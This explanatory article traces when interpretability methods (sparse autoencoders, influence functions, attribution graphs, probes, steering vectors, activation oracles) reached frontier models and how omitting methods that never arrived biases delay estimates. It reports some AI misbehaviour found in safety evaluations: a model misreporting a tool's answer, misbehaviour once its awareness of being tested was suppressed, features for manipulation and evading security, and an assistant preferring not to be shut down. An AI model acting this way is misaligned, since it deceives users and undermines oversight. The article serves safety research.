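# Interpretability methods that never reached frontier models, and how leaving them out biases estimates of delay

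## What interpretability methods do and why their delays are measured

Mechanistic interpretability is machine-learning research that tries to explain how a neural network produces its outputs from the numbers inside it. Researchers usually develop its methods on small networks, where experiments take less compute and explanations are easier to check. They then try to apply the methods to frontier models, the most capable models of the day. A method arrives when it is first applied to a frontier model, and its lag is the time from its first publication to its arrival. Some methods have arrived and others have been used only on small networks, so anyone estimating how long the next method will take to arrive has to decide how to treat those that haven't.

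### Inside a language model

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Its weights are the numbers in that arithmetic that training adjusts, and they stay fixed afterwards. Its activations are the intermediate results, which change with each input. Anyone with a copy of the network can inspect every weight and activation, but the numbers are not labeled with what they represent.

Today's leading language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. These numbers start as an encoding of the token, and each layer adds to them. A layer has two blocks. The attention block has several attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. Some of a head's weights determine which earlier tokens it copies from, and the rest determine what it copies.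 The MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron", also called a feed-forward network) processes each token separately. Each of its neurons activates when the residual stream matches a certain pattern, and then adds its own contribution to the stream.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field, write the work of one layer as a sum, leaving out some rescaling steps:

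new stream = old stream + attention(old stream) + MLP(old stream + attention(old stream))

Much of interpretability is possible because each part of the network only adds to the stream. A researcher can therefore remove one part's contribution, or replace it with a different one, and let the rest of the network run. After the last layer, the network converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. A higher logit means a more probable token.

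### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation means removing or overwriting part of a network's computation to see what changes. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used it in *Interpretability in the Wild* to work out how GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary". They measured performance by subtracting the wrong name's logit, or score, from the right name's. The difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 such sentences, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

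The crudest way to test whether an attention head matters here is to set its output to zero. But zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may depend on the head's usual output as a baseline. Wang and colleagues got noisy results this way, so they instead replaced the output with its average over sentences that had the same grammatical structure but contained three unrelated names. The average keeps the head's information about grammar and removes its information about who gave the drink to whom.

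Activation patching is a more selective form of ablation that replaces an internal value with its value on another input. Suppose a second sentence is identical except that Mary gives the drink, so the right answer becomes "John". A researcher runs the network on this sentence and saves the head's output, then runs the original sentence with the saved output pasted in at that head and lets the later layers continue from there. If the lead of "Mary" over "John" shrinks, the network needed the head's original output to get the answer. In the reverse experiment, the researcher pastes a value from the original sentence into the run on the altered one. If "Mary" comes back, that value was enough to restore the answer.

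Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the choice of the second sentence limits what a patch can find. Changing only the giver changes both the correct name and its position, from the first name in the sentence to the second. Swapping the two names throughout changes the correct name but leaves it in first position, so patching a head that carries only the position would have no effect. The results also don't support claims about other kinds of sentences.

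A patch can leave the output unchanged even when the patched part matters. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide to these techniques for non-experts, gives the rule that if the output stays the same, the relevant information was elsewhere in the network. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that this rule fails when the network needs two parts together, because restoring one does nothing while the other still holds the wrong value. Removing parts can also mislead. When Wang and colleagues removed all the heads they had identified as copying the right name to the output, the score difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that do not normally copy the name took over.

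### Circuits and faithfulness

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that carries out a given behaviour. Wang and colleagues found a circuit for the John and Mary sentences that uses 26 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 Small. Roughly, some heads detect that a name has occurred twice, others turn attention away from the repeated name, and a third group copies the remaining name.

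To test the circuit, they ablated the attention heads outside it and measured how well what remained did the task. The score difference fell from 3.56 by 0.46, leaving 87% of the original. This is one way to measure faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the network computes.

The number is less reassuring than it sounds, because a plainly incomplete circuit could also score well. A version without the backup heads and some heads that push against the right answer came within 0.1 of the whole model's score. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested whether the circuit and the whole model responded similarly when the same heads were removed from both. Removing random sets of heads revealed no serious mismatch, but a deliberate search found sets whose removal left the two scores as much as 3.09 apart. A full check would require testing all of the roughly 67 million subsets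 of the circuit's 26 heads, and each additional head would double that number.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Neurons are finer units than heads, and early researchers hoped to find one neuron per concept, but most neurons don't match a single concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a one-layer language model that becomes active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One potential cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features (roughly, distinct properties of the input) than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. This works because only a few features are present at any one moment.

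Bricken and colleagues tried training networks without superposition and concluded that this would not stop neurons from having mixed meanings. Their example is an imaginary network with a single neuron, either on or off, and four equally common inputs, each followed by a different token. If the neuron comes on for only one input, the network predicts that input's next token correctly but must split its prediction evenly among three tokens for the others. Its average loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce, is then ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron comes on for two inputs, the network always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two inputs, even though the example involves no superposition.

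That left the option of untangling a network after training. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Let x be the list of activations in one layer for one token. The SAE approximates it as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where b is a constant, each d is a direction (a fixed pattern across the neurons) and each f records how strongly that feature is active. The first half of the SAE computes the f values from x and sets any negative ones to zero. The second half multiplies each f by its direction and adds up the results to rebuild x. Training penalises the SAE for errors in the rebuilt x and also for the total size of the f values, which drives most of them to zero. Recovering a long list of features from a short list of activations would otherwise be hopeless, since many different long lists would fit.

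Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on eight billion activation samples from a layer of just 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. Many of the features they examined had a recognisable meaning. They also looked for a simple measure of success, comparable to loss in ordinary training, but found nothing satisfactory.

### How far apart the models are

A toy model is a network trained on an artificial task so that researchers can know or check how it works, and it may have only a few neurons. The 512-neuron network learned from ordinary text, so it counts as a small model, though an extremely small one. GPT-2 Small has about 124 million weights.

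At the other end of the scale are models such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi's November 2026 newsletter issue *AI #195* lists among the newest releases. Neither company usually publishes weight counts, so the comparison is rough. Astral Codex Ten's lay guide, *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, puts a modern AI at millions of neurons and trillions of weights. Even one trillion weights is about 8,000 times as many as GPT-2 Small has.

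There are signs that large networks differ from small ones in more than size, so extending a method to them may take more than a bigger computing budget. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 Medium, the next model up from GPT-2 Small, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads with a direct effect on the answer, but some of those heads did not attend to the names at all, and the account from GPT-2 Small did not cover them. Astral Codex Ten's summary of 2024 and 2025 is more pessimistic: techniques that had worked on artificially simple networks failed on real language models, and different teams that mapped the features of the same model got different maps. That is a broad verdict from outside the field, and it does not hold for every method, but it is reason enough not to assume that a method that works on a small model will work on a large one.

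### Why anyone measures the lag

People usually measure these delays because they worry about time. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described a "race between interpretability and model intelligence" in his spring 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He bet that interpretability would be a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models within five to ten years, but he thought AI systems with the abilities of a country of geniuses might exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. In November 2026, Zvi considered it possible, but not certain, that superintelligent AI researchers would arrive within a year.

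Small errors in dates like these matter. Amodei argued that a lead of one or two years over China, secured by export controls on chips, could decide whether such diagnosis works by the time the most powerful systems exist. A two-year error in the estimated lag would be as large as the lead he hoped for. The estimate also matters for smaller decisions, such as which method to fund, or whether a company's safety plan may rely on a tool that so far works only on GPT-2 Small.

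SAEs moved from the 512-neuron network to Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model in which, by Amodei's account, Anthropic found over 30 million features (a small fraction, he thought, of those present). Averaging the lags of a few such successes to forecast delays can be misleading, because the average covers only methods that reached frontier models. A planner with a new method also needs to know how likely it is to reach them at all, which can't be worked out from the successes alone. The average would leave out causal scrubbing, the circuit-finding algorithm ACDC and parameter decomposition. Statisticians treat this kind of gap as truncation or censoring.

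Working on a small model does not by itself mean a method has failed. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) returned to GPT-2 Small and the John and Mary task three and a half years after Wang and colleagues used them. This was a sensible choice because the task's one-word answer is easy to score and there is earlier work to compare with. So a method that has not reached a frontier model may be stuck on small models, or it may be new, or the people using it may not need a larger model.

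To estimate the delay better, researchers can record when each method first appeared, when, if ever, someone first applied it to a frontier model, and for what use. They can then list the published methods that have not reached a frontier model and trace the history of each, including any successor that took over its task, to see whether progress towards larger models has stopped. After recalculating the lag with these methods included, they can ask what holds each one back. An engineering obstacle is one that more computing power, better code, more staff or access to the model would remove, while a conceptual obstacle would remain even if all of these were unlimited.

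## Fixing the start and finish dates of a method

A method's lag depends on the choice of start and finish dates. For sparse autoencoders (SAEs), reasonable choices give lags from 7 to 59 months. An average over several methods means little if one lag is measured from the first sketch of an idea and another from a finished paper. So anyone who collects lags has to decide beforehand which events mark the start and finish, and whether to time a single algorithm or the whole line of methods that grew out of it.

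### When the clock starts

One option is to date a method from the first statement of its idea, which can be very early because interpretability borrows heavily from older fields. Influence functions, for example, estimate how a model would change if its training data contained one more example. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, trace them to a 1974 statistics paper, and deep-learning researchers took them up only in 2017. A planner can't use those 43 years to estimate how fast methods move from small networks to large ones.

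A method's start date could be its first demonstration on any neural network, including toy models, or its first demonstration on a language model. The better choice depends on where the forecaster's own method has been shown to work. If it has just worked on GPT-2 Small, the forecaster needs to know how long earlier methods took from that same point. If it has worked only on a toy model, a delay measured from the first language model demonstration will be too short, because it leaves out the time earlier methods needed to get from toy models to language models.

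When nothing else settles a method's start date, a sensible default is the date of the first publication showing the method working on any neural network. A preprint or blog post should count, since other people can start building on the work from that day. This default still understates the delay for methods from AI companies, whose staff can use a method internally for months before publishing it.

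### What counts as arriving

A method can arrive at frontier models at three levels. The lowest is a run, in which someone applies the method to a model of frontier size and gets the method's normal kind of output, such as a dictionary of features. This takes computing power, working code and access to the weights. The next level is a result, which is a substantive finding about a developer's production model, the kind customers use. Someone should in principle be able to check the finding by other means. The highest level is use in a release assessment, the testing a developer does before putting a model on the market. Developers describe these tests in a system card, a long technical report that accompanies the model.

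Even the highest level does not show that a company relied on the method. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 covers several interpretability methods, and its abstract describes the work as experimenting with them as practical tools. Anthropic relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a staff survey for one of the hardest judgements in the document, whether the model could fully automate a junior researcher's work. None of the 16 survey participants thought it could. So a release-level date marks when a method became part of the testing, which may be well before anyone would delay a release because of it.

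Whether "frontier" refers to size or ability also matters, since size is only a rough guide to ability. A developer's cheaper models may be widely used commercially without being among the most capable. An open model with a trillion weights may be as large as any on the market and still be less capable than the best closed ones. Recording which model a method reached is safer than recording only that it "arrived".

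### One algorithm or a line of methods

Methods seldom reach a large model in their original form. Researchers replace a slow step with a faster one, or keep the main idea and change what they apply it to. Timing a single algorithm gives a clear start date, but it can make the original look like a failure when a successor did the same job on a frontier model. Timing the original and its successors together avoids this, but the start date is earlier and researchers may disagree about which successors to include.

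Anyone measuring these delays can choose either, but has to apply the same choice to methods that reached frontier models and methods that did not. If they credit SAEs with everything that descends from earlier work on sparse coding, they should also credit ACDC, an algorithm that finds circuits by removing connections, with its successors.

### Sparse autoencoders, dated several ways

The earliest plausible start for SAEs on transformers is March 2021. Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, studied BERT, a 12-layer language model from Google. They took the list of numbers that BERT holds for each word at each layer and wrote it as a sparse sum:

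x = Φα + ε, with no entry of α below zero

Here x is the list of numbers, each column of Φ is a fixed direction they called a transformer factor, α holds the strength of each factor, and ε is leftover noise. Apart from a constant, this is the same sum an SAE computes. They learned one dictionary for all the layers together, which let them watch a factor develop as BERT processed a sentence. At the bottom of the network, one factor responded to the word "left" in every sense. By layer 4 it responded almost only to the verb, as in "he left his family". A simple classifier using only this factor separated the verb from other uses with an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 96.5%. A copy of BERT trained to label parts of speech scored 96.3%.

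Yun and colleagues' method differs from an SAE mainly in how it finds α. It uses an iterative search to find the strengths that best fit each list, whereas an SAE computes them in one pass through a small network. Bricken and colleagues tried several of the classic methods before settling on SAEs in 2023, and gave two reasons. SAEs could handle very large datasets, and an iterative search might be too powerful, recovering features from the activations that the language model itself could not access. The change made the approach practical at scale. March 2021 is therefore a fair start date for the line of methods but a poor one for the SAE as an algorithm.

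The method has origins before 2021. Yun and colleagues cite work from 2015 onwards that broke down word vectors (fixed lists of numbers, one per word, that ignore context) in the same way. Their co-author Bruno Olshausen had helped to introduce sparse coding in neuroscience in the 1990s.

The next candidate is *Toy Models of Superposition*, which Anthropic published in September 2022. According to Bricken and colleagues, it described three strategies for finding features hidden by superposition: build models without superposition, apply dictionary learning to ordinary models, or combine the two. The paper therefore set out a plan for SAEs. Anthropic's later work started from that plan, even though the demonstration on BERT had come 18 months earlier.

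Other researchers took up the plan before Anthropic published its own results. An interim report from December 2022 showed that a simple SAE could recover known features from artificial data, but the results on a small language model were unclear. Cunningham and colleagues published a paper on language models in September 2023, and Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published theirs on 4 October 2023.

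For the finish date, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) names Anthropic and OpenAI as the first groups to apply SAEs to their own proprietary models, both in 2024. Anthropic's paper on Claude 3 Sonnet, published in May of that year, counts as a result because it reported features with recognisable meanings in a production model, including one for sycophantic praise.

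The lag to May 2024, in calendar months, is 38 from the work on BERT, 20 from *Toy Models of Superposition*, 17 from the interim report, 8 from Cunningham and colleagues, and 7 from Bricken and colleagues. For the same history, the choice of start date makes the longest lag more than five times the shortest.

The choice of finish date also changes the lags. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* includes SAE features in its alignment tests, and Fortune (2025) dates its publication to the week before 6 October 2025. If this card counts as the first use in a release assessment, every lag grows by 16 months, and the longest becomes 54 months. An earlier card may have used SAEs in some smaller way, so 54 months is best read as an upper limit.

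People are most likely to quote the lags of 7 and 8 months, but these should be interpreted with care because Anthropic produced both the October 2023 paper and the one on Claude 3 Sonnet. Adly Templeton was a core contributor to the first and lead author of the second. The team already had the larger model, the computing power and the intention to scale up. A university group with a promising result on a one-layer network would have none of these, so it should expect a longer wait.

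### Whether Claude 3 Sonnet was a frontier model

Anthropic released Claude 3 Sonnet in March 2024 together with a more capable model, Opus, and a less capable one, Haiku. Sonnet therefore does not meet a strict reading of "among the most capable".

Whether Claude 3 Sonnet counts as a frontier model hardly affects the lag, though. OpenAI published its SAEs for GPT-4 in June 2024, and Shu and colleagues describe a feature from that work that responds to remarks about human imperfection. GPT-4 was more than a year old by then but still among the top models. Using GPT-4 instead of Claude 3 Sonnet adds one month to each lag. An even stricter rule, requiring a developer's best model at the time of the work, could move the finish date into 2025. May 2024 is a reasonable date as long as the record includes the model's name. Some researchers later found SAEs disappointing, but that does not change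 when they reached a frontier model.

### Influence functions, a late arrival

Influence functions took much longer, and for several years it was unclear whether they worked in deep networks at all. They answer a question about training data: if a certain text had been added to what the model learned from, how much more or less likely would a certain answer be? Retraining the model to find out would be far too expensive, so the method estimates the effect from the finished model:

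influence of z on f = −(gradient of f) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the loss on z)

Here z is the training text and f is the quantity of interest, such as the log-probability of the answer. A gradient lists how much a quantity would change with a small change in each weight. H, the Hessian, is a table of how the slope of the training loss in each weight depends on every weight. Multiplying one text's gradient by the inverse of H estimates where the weights would end up. For a model with 52 billion weights, the full table would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries.

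Koh and Liang (2017) brought the method to deep learning in March 2017 with *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. They computed products of the Hessian H with vectors instead of H itself, which takes much less computation. They found the estimates useful for tracing errors in datasets and for debugging, even on networks that broke the theory's assumptions. Those networks were convolutional image models, small by later standards.

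*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) tested influence estimates across several image datasets and network designs. The estimates were fairly accurate in small, shallow networks but often wrong in deep and wide ones such as ResNet-50. Weight decay, a routine training setting, also affected their quality. A reader in June 2020, 39 months after Koh and Liang's paper, could have concluded that the method would never scale.

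Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) were more hopeful in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* They agreed that the estimates often failed to match the effect of removing an example and retraining the network, but found that they did match what they named the proximal Bregman response function. Roughly, this describes how a trained network would adjust to one example if it had to stay close to its present weights and predictions. That is still enough to find influential or mislabelled examples. As late as May 2023, *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* considered whether researchers should abandon the method for explanation and debugging. It concluded that influence functions can predict the effect of a limited amount of further training on slightly altered data, but become less accurate as that training continues.

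Three months later Grosse and colleagues applied the method to a language model with 52 billion weights, more than 170 times the previous record, which they give as 300 million weights, in image models. Two parts of the method had been too slow at this scale. The calculation with H could take thousands of steps, each about as slow as computing a gradient, so they replaced it with an approximation called EK-FAC that was much faster and about as accurate. The method also needed a gradient for every candidate training text, computed again for each question. They reused each gradient for dozens of questions and narrowed the candidates with a fast word-matching filter.

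Studying the larger model was worth the effort. In one test, an AI assistant was asked to agree to being shut down and answered that it would rather go on existing. For a model with 810 million weights, the 20 most influential training texts shared short strings of words with the exchange but had little to do with its meaning. For the 52-billion-weight model, the most influential text was a science fiction passage about a computer named Hal whose crew was about to leave it behind, and the next described a man struggling to survive in a desert. Surprisingly, Grosse and colleagues also found that influence fell almost to zero when the key phrases of a training text came in the opposite order.

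March 2017 to August 2023 is 77 months, but it is debatable whether influence functions had reached a frontier model by then. Grosse and colleagues describe their models as "far smaller than the current state-of-the-art", and GPT-4 had been on sale for months. They also worked only with models that had not yet gone through the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Under a strict definition of a frontier model, influence functions stay on the list of methods that have not reached one. It seems fairer to count a late run just below the frontier, because the model had about 420 times as many weights as GPT-2 Small and the computing demands that had limited the method to small models had largely gone.

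The later version of the method also claimed less than the original. Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against the response function that Bae and colleagues had identified, and left open how well that function captures the training effects people care about. If we define the method as one that predicts the outcome of retraining, it still has not reached deep networks of any size, so the 77-month delay applies to the line of methods as a whole.

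Not all later work stayed at that scale. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) extends the approach to models trained in several stages and includes a test on a tiny transformer with about 1.6 million weights in the analyzed parts. A later experiment on a small model therefore doesn't show that a method never reached a larger one.

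### From transcoders to attribution graphs

Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Neel Nanda published their paper on transcoders in June 2024. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it uses a few active features to predict an MLP block's output from the block's input, rather than to reconstruct its own input. Researchers can therefore substitute it for the block and trace how features in one layer affect features in the next. Anthropic developed the idea into attribution graphs, which show the features that led to a particular output and the connections among them. It published a large set of these graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku in March 2025, 9 months after the transcoder paper.

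Haiku was Anthropic's small commercial model, so the objection to Claude 3 Sonnet applies even more strongly to it. By February 2026, Anthropic had used attribution graphs in the release assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, clearly a frontier model, which makes the lag 20 months.

In one of these tests, a tool returned 492 as the answer to a maths problem whose correct answer was 491. Opus 4.6 told the user that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception had appeared in the initial analysis, so Anthropic wanted to know whether the model was trying to mislead the user. The attribution graph showed two competing mechanisms. One used the tool's answer, and the other used an answer the model had already calculated when it read the question. The second mechanism determined the model's report. This suggested a mix-up rather than an attempt to deceive, although features for deception became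 active after the model had written the wrong report. The finding is specific and other methods can test it, so it would count as a result even outside a system card.

Anthropic built the graphs for Opus 4.6 from crosscoders instead of transcoders. Crosscoders are relatives of the SAE that learn features across several layers at once. This arrival counts for the original transcoder under the line-of-methods rule, because crosscoders replaced it as the source of the graph's features and connections, but not under the single-algorithm rule.

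### Probes and steering vectors

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to see whether they contain information such as a word's part of speech. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio proposed linear probes in October 2016, using image networks. Yun and colleagues cite studies that had probed transformers by 2019, and note that a probe can confirm only a structure that the researcher already thought to look for.

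Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* lists probing among its investigations. That puts the lag from October 2016 at 107 months, the longest of any method here and probably the least reliable figure. Probes are so easy to train that anyone with access to a model's activations can do it in an afternoon. Somebody at an AI company very likely did so years before 2025 and saw no reason to publish. So 107 months is an upper limit, and the true lag may be much shorter.

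The finish date for steering vectors depends on what counts as the same method. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a network's activations to push its behaviour one way, or subtract to push it the other way. Nishant Subramani and colleagues extracted such vectors from GPT-2 in May 2022. In May 2024 Anthropic steered Claude 3 Sonnet by turning sparse autoencoder (SAE) features up and down, which also works by adding a direction to the activations. If that counts, the lag is 24 months. If only vectors made without an SAE count, the earliest secure date is that of the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card, September 2025, and the lag is 40 months.

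The vectors in that card came from pairs of sentences. Anthropic ran the model on "The following is a fictional scenario." and "The following is a real scenario.", then subtracted the second sentence's final-token activations from the first's. The difference should point roughly from real to fictional. Anthropic made four vectors this way and chose ten SAE features that also seemed related to the model's awareness of being tested. It then suppressed each vector and feature while the model worked through 100 artificial scenarios that tempted it to misbehave.

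Without steering, the model's output mentioned that this might be a test in over 80% of cases, and it never misbehaved. Suppressing any of the vectors made such statements less frequent, and suppressing some of them led to misbehaviour in up to 8 or 9% of cases. Steering with ten randomly chosen SAE features at the same strength affected these statements less and caused no misbehaviour. This makes it less likely that steering merely damaged the model, though Anthropic tuned the strengths by hand and could not rule out some loss of reasoning ability.

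### Methods that arrived within months

The Sonnet 4.5 card also uses logit diff amplification, which exaggerates the difference between two versions of a model. At each token it computes

amplified logits = target + α × (target − previous)

where "target" and "previous" stand for the logits, or token scores, of the two versions. With α at 0 the output is that of the newer model, with α at −1 it is that of the older one, and with α at 1 the difference is twice its natural size. This makes rare behaviour easier to spot. Anthropic credits the technique to a 2025 publication by Aranguri and McGrath at Goodfire, an interpretability company, so the lag was at most 8 months. It's a borderline case for interpretability, because it compares only the models' outputs and never looks inside either of them.

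Activation oracles reached a frontier model even faster. An activation oracle is a copy of a model fine-tuned to take activations as input and describe in words what they represent. Karvonen and colleagues published the idea in December 2025, and Anthropic used it on Claude Opus 4.6 two months later. In one case, an early version of the model replied in Russian to a message written entirely in English. The oracle's descriptions of activations near the start of the message already mentioned Russian, before anything in the text directly suggested it.

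The two-month lag reflects publication habits at least as much as the difficulty of the work. Anthropic describes the December paper as its own earlier research, so the people who would use the method already had it. The oracle used for Opus 4.6 also differed from the published design, because it wrote free-form descriptions instead of answering researchers' questions. Anthropic left the details of its training to a later paper. If the lag is measured for that version, it is negative, because the method was used on a frontier model before it was first published.

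These methods appeared in more than one card. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's work on the later Claude Mythos Preview, again lists SAE features, including ones for strategic manipulation and for getting around security. But every release-level date given here comes from Anthropic, and other developers may be slower or publish less.

### Sparse autoencoders outside the model's developer

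All of the SAE work on Claude and GPT-4 came from the companies that made the models. The finish date is later for outsiders because they need a large model with public weights. *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes SAEs that Goodfire trained on DeepSeek R1, an open model with 671 billion weights. On 25 February 2026, Goodfire published an account of an SAE for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion weights.

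Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* is mostly about collecting the training data. An SAE for a model of this size needs activations from billions of tokens. Goodfire collected three billion from a single layer, which took up about 33 terabytes after compression. At 100 tokens a second, this would have taken almost a year. Goodfire modified software designed to serve the model to many users at once and reached 14,000 tokens a second on a machine with eight GPUs, so ten such machines could finish in six hours. Goodfire then used the SAE's features to steer the model's written reasoning as the model produced it.

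This run used Kimi K2 Thinking, a model of frontier size, and included a demonstration of steering. It came 28 months after Bricken and colleagues' paper and 59 months after the work on BERT. Claude Opus 4.6 was out by then, and Kimi K2 Thinking was probably not among the most capable models, so readers who care more about ability than size may want to leave this date out. It is still the more relevant date for anyone working outside the large AI companies.

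### The lags side by side

In the table, "run", "result" and "release" are the levels of arrival, and lags are in calendar months. Each method starts by default at its first demonstration on a neural network, except in the two rows that show other starts for SAEs.

| Method | Start | Finish | Level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs, as a line of methods | March 2021, BERT | May 2024, Claude 3 Sonnet | result | 38 |
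| SAEs, from the statement of the plan | September 2022, *Toy Models of Superposition* | May 2024, Claude 3 Sonnet | result | 20 |
| SAEs, from the first full papers on language models | September or October 2023 | May 2024, Claude 3 Sonnet | result | 7 to 8 |
| SAEs, as a line of methods | March 2021, BERT | September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | release | 54 at most |
| SAEs, outside the model's developer | March 2021, BERT | February 2026, Kimi K2 Thinking | run | 59 |
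| Influence functions | March 2017, image networks | August 2023, 52-billion-weight model | run, just below the frontier | 77 |
| Transcoders and attribution graphs | June 2024 | March 2025, Claude 3.5 Haiku | result, small commercial model | 9 |
| Transcoders and attribution graphs | June 2024 | February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 | release | 20 |
| Probes | October 2016, image networks | September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | release | 107 at most |
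| Steering vectors, including SAE directions | May 2022, GPT-2 | May 2024, Claude 3 Sonnet | result | 24 |
| Steering vectors made without an SAE | May 2022, GPT-2 | September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | release | 40 at most |
| Logit diff amplification | 2025 | September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | release | 8 at most |
| Activation oracles | December 2025 | February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 | release | 2 |

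Five of the rows cover SAEs, so the rows are not independent observations, and an average of the last column would count the same history five times. An average needs one row per method, with the same rule for the start and the same level of arrival for each. With so few methods, one disputed case can shift the average a good deal. For example, taking influence functions off the list would remove the longest lag that is not just an upper limit.

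No published study appears to measure these lags systematically across methods. Histories of single methods come closest. Shu and colleagues, for instance, divide the history of SAEs into work on individual neurons in 2022 and 2023, a move to small language models in late 2023, and the step to large proprietary models in 2024. Those stages agree with the dates above, but they cover a method that succeeded, and they start after the work on BERT.

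## How leaving out methods that never arrived distorts the delay

A list of interpretability methods that have reached frontier models leaves out slow methods that will arrive after the list is compiled and methods that will never arrive. Leaving out the slow methods makes the typical delay look too short, and leaving out the ones that never arrive makes arrival look more certain than it is.

### Why the recorded lags are too short

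Suppose researchers published 100 methods on the same day four years ago, and all of them will reach a frontier model eventually. Suppose also that their lags follow an exponential distribution with a mean of four years, so that a method still waiting has the same chance of arriving next month whatever its age. The share that has arrived after t years is then

1 − e^(−t/4)

Suppose 100 methods are published at the same time, and their delays before reaching a frontier model follow an exponential distribution with a mean of four years. After four years, about 63 of them (1 − 1/e, or 63%) would have arrived. The average delay among those 63 would be about 1.7 years, less than half the true mean.

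To see where the 1.7 comes from, split the true mean into two parts. The 37 missing methods have already waited four years. Since their chances don't change with age, they will wait another four on average, which makes eight. If m is the average lag of the methods that have arrived, then

4 = 0.632 × m + 0.368 × 8

and m is 1.67 years. The list contains no lag above four years because nobody could have observed one yet.

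Data like these are right-truncated, meaning a case is included only if its event has happened by a certain date. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021) reviews the problem for diseases. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers estimating the time from first symptoms to death often had records only of people who had already died.

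The error grows when many of the methods are recent. If the 100 methods had appeared at a steady rate over the four years, only 37 would have arrived by now, with an average lag of 1.1 years. In a field that publishes more methods every year, the error is even larger because recent methods make up more of the total. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that ignoring truncation can cut the estimated mean by up to half in a fast-growing epidemic with long delays. It also reports that in early 2020 the average time from COVID-19 infection to symptoms was estimated at 3.49 days without a correction and 4.69 days with one. The uncorrected estimate implied that a quarantine would need to last 10 days to cover 99% of cases, while the corrected one implied 14 days.

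Truncation can also make methods seem to be arriving faster than before. If the true mean lag stays at four years for all methods, old and new, the methods that have arrived will have an average lag of 2.7 years among those published eight years ago, and just under six months among those published one year ago. Influence functions took 77 months to arrive and activation oracles took two. Some of this apparent acceleration may be real, but activation oracles date from December 2025, and no method published that month can have a recorded lag of more than a year until December 2026.

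### Keeping the missing methods in the count

The remedy is to record each method when it is first published, whether or not it has reached a frontier model. Charniga and colleagues show how much this choice matters by drawing the same set of delays twice. In one drawing, cases enter the data at their first event, so an unfinished delay is right-censored, meaning that it stays in the data but the analyst knows only that it exceeds its present length. In the other, cases enter at their second event, so unfinished delays are missing from the data.

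Histories of successful methods usually start from a method's use on a frontier model and work back to its introduction. For example, someone notices that Anthropic has used SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then looks up when SAEs began. *Regression models for right truncated data with applications to AIDS incubation times* (Kalbfleisch and Lawless, 1991) defines a lag as right-truncated when it comes under observation at the second event and the first event is dated afterwards.

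Right-censored cases are useful even though their lags are incomplete. If lags are exponential, the best estimate of their mean is the total time all methods have waited divided by the number that arrived. In the example, the 63 methods that arrived waited a total of 106 years, and the other 37 have waited 147 years so far. Dividing the combined 253 years by 63.2 (the unrounded number of arrivals) gives the true mean of 4.0 years, even though more than a third of the lags are still unknown. Real lags may not be exponential, but the time spent waiting is evidence about them whatever their distribution.

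Statisticians can partly correct a list of arrivals without knowing what is missing from it. Seaman and colleagues describe one technique that counts time backwards from the second event, so that standard methods can handle the problem. This recovers the relative frequency of lags up to the longest one that could have been observed, but not the share of cases with longer lags, which could in principle be anything from almost none to almost all.

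For example, 100 methods published four years ago might have reached frontier models with an average lag of 1.7 years. They could be the first of 158 methods that will all eventually arrive, or the only 100 out of 1,000 that ever will. The list of arrivals could be identical in both cases. A forecaster can get a definite answer by assuming that lags follow an exponential or some other curve, but Seaman and colleagues warn against being reassured by a good fit. The data can test the curve only over the range of observed lags, and the disputed part lies beyond that range.

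### Methods that never arrive

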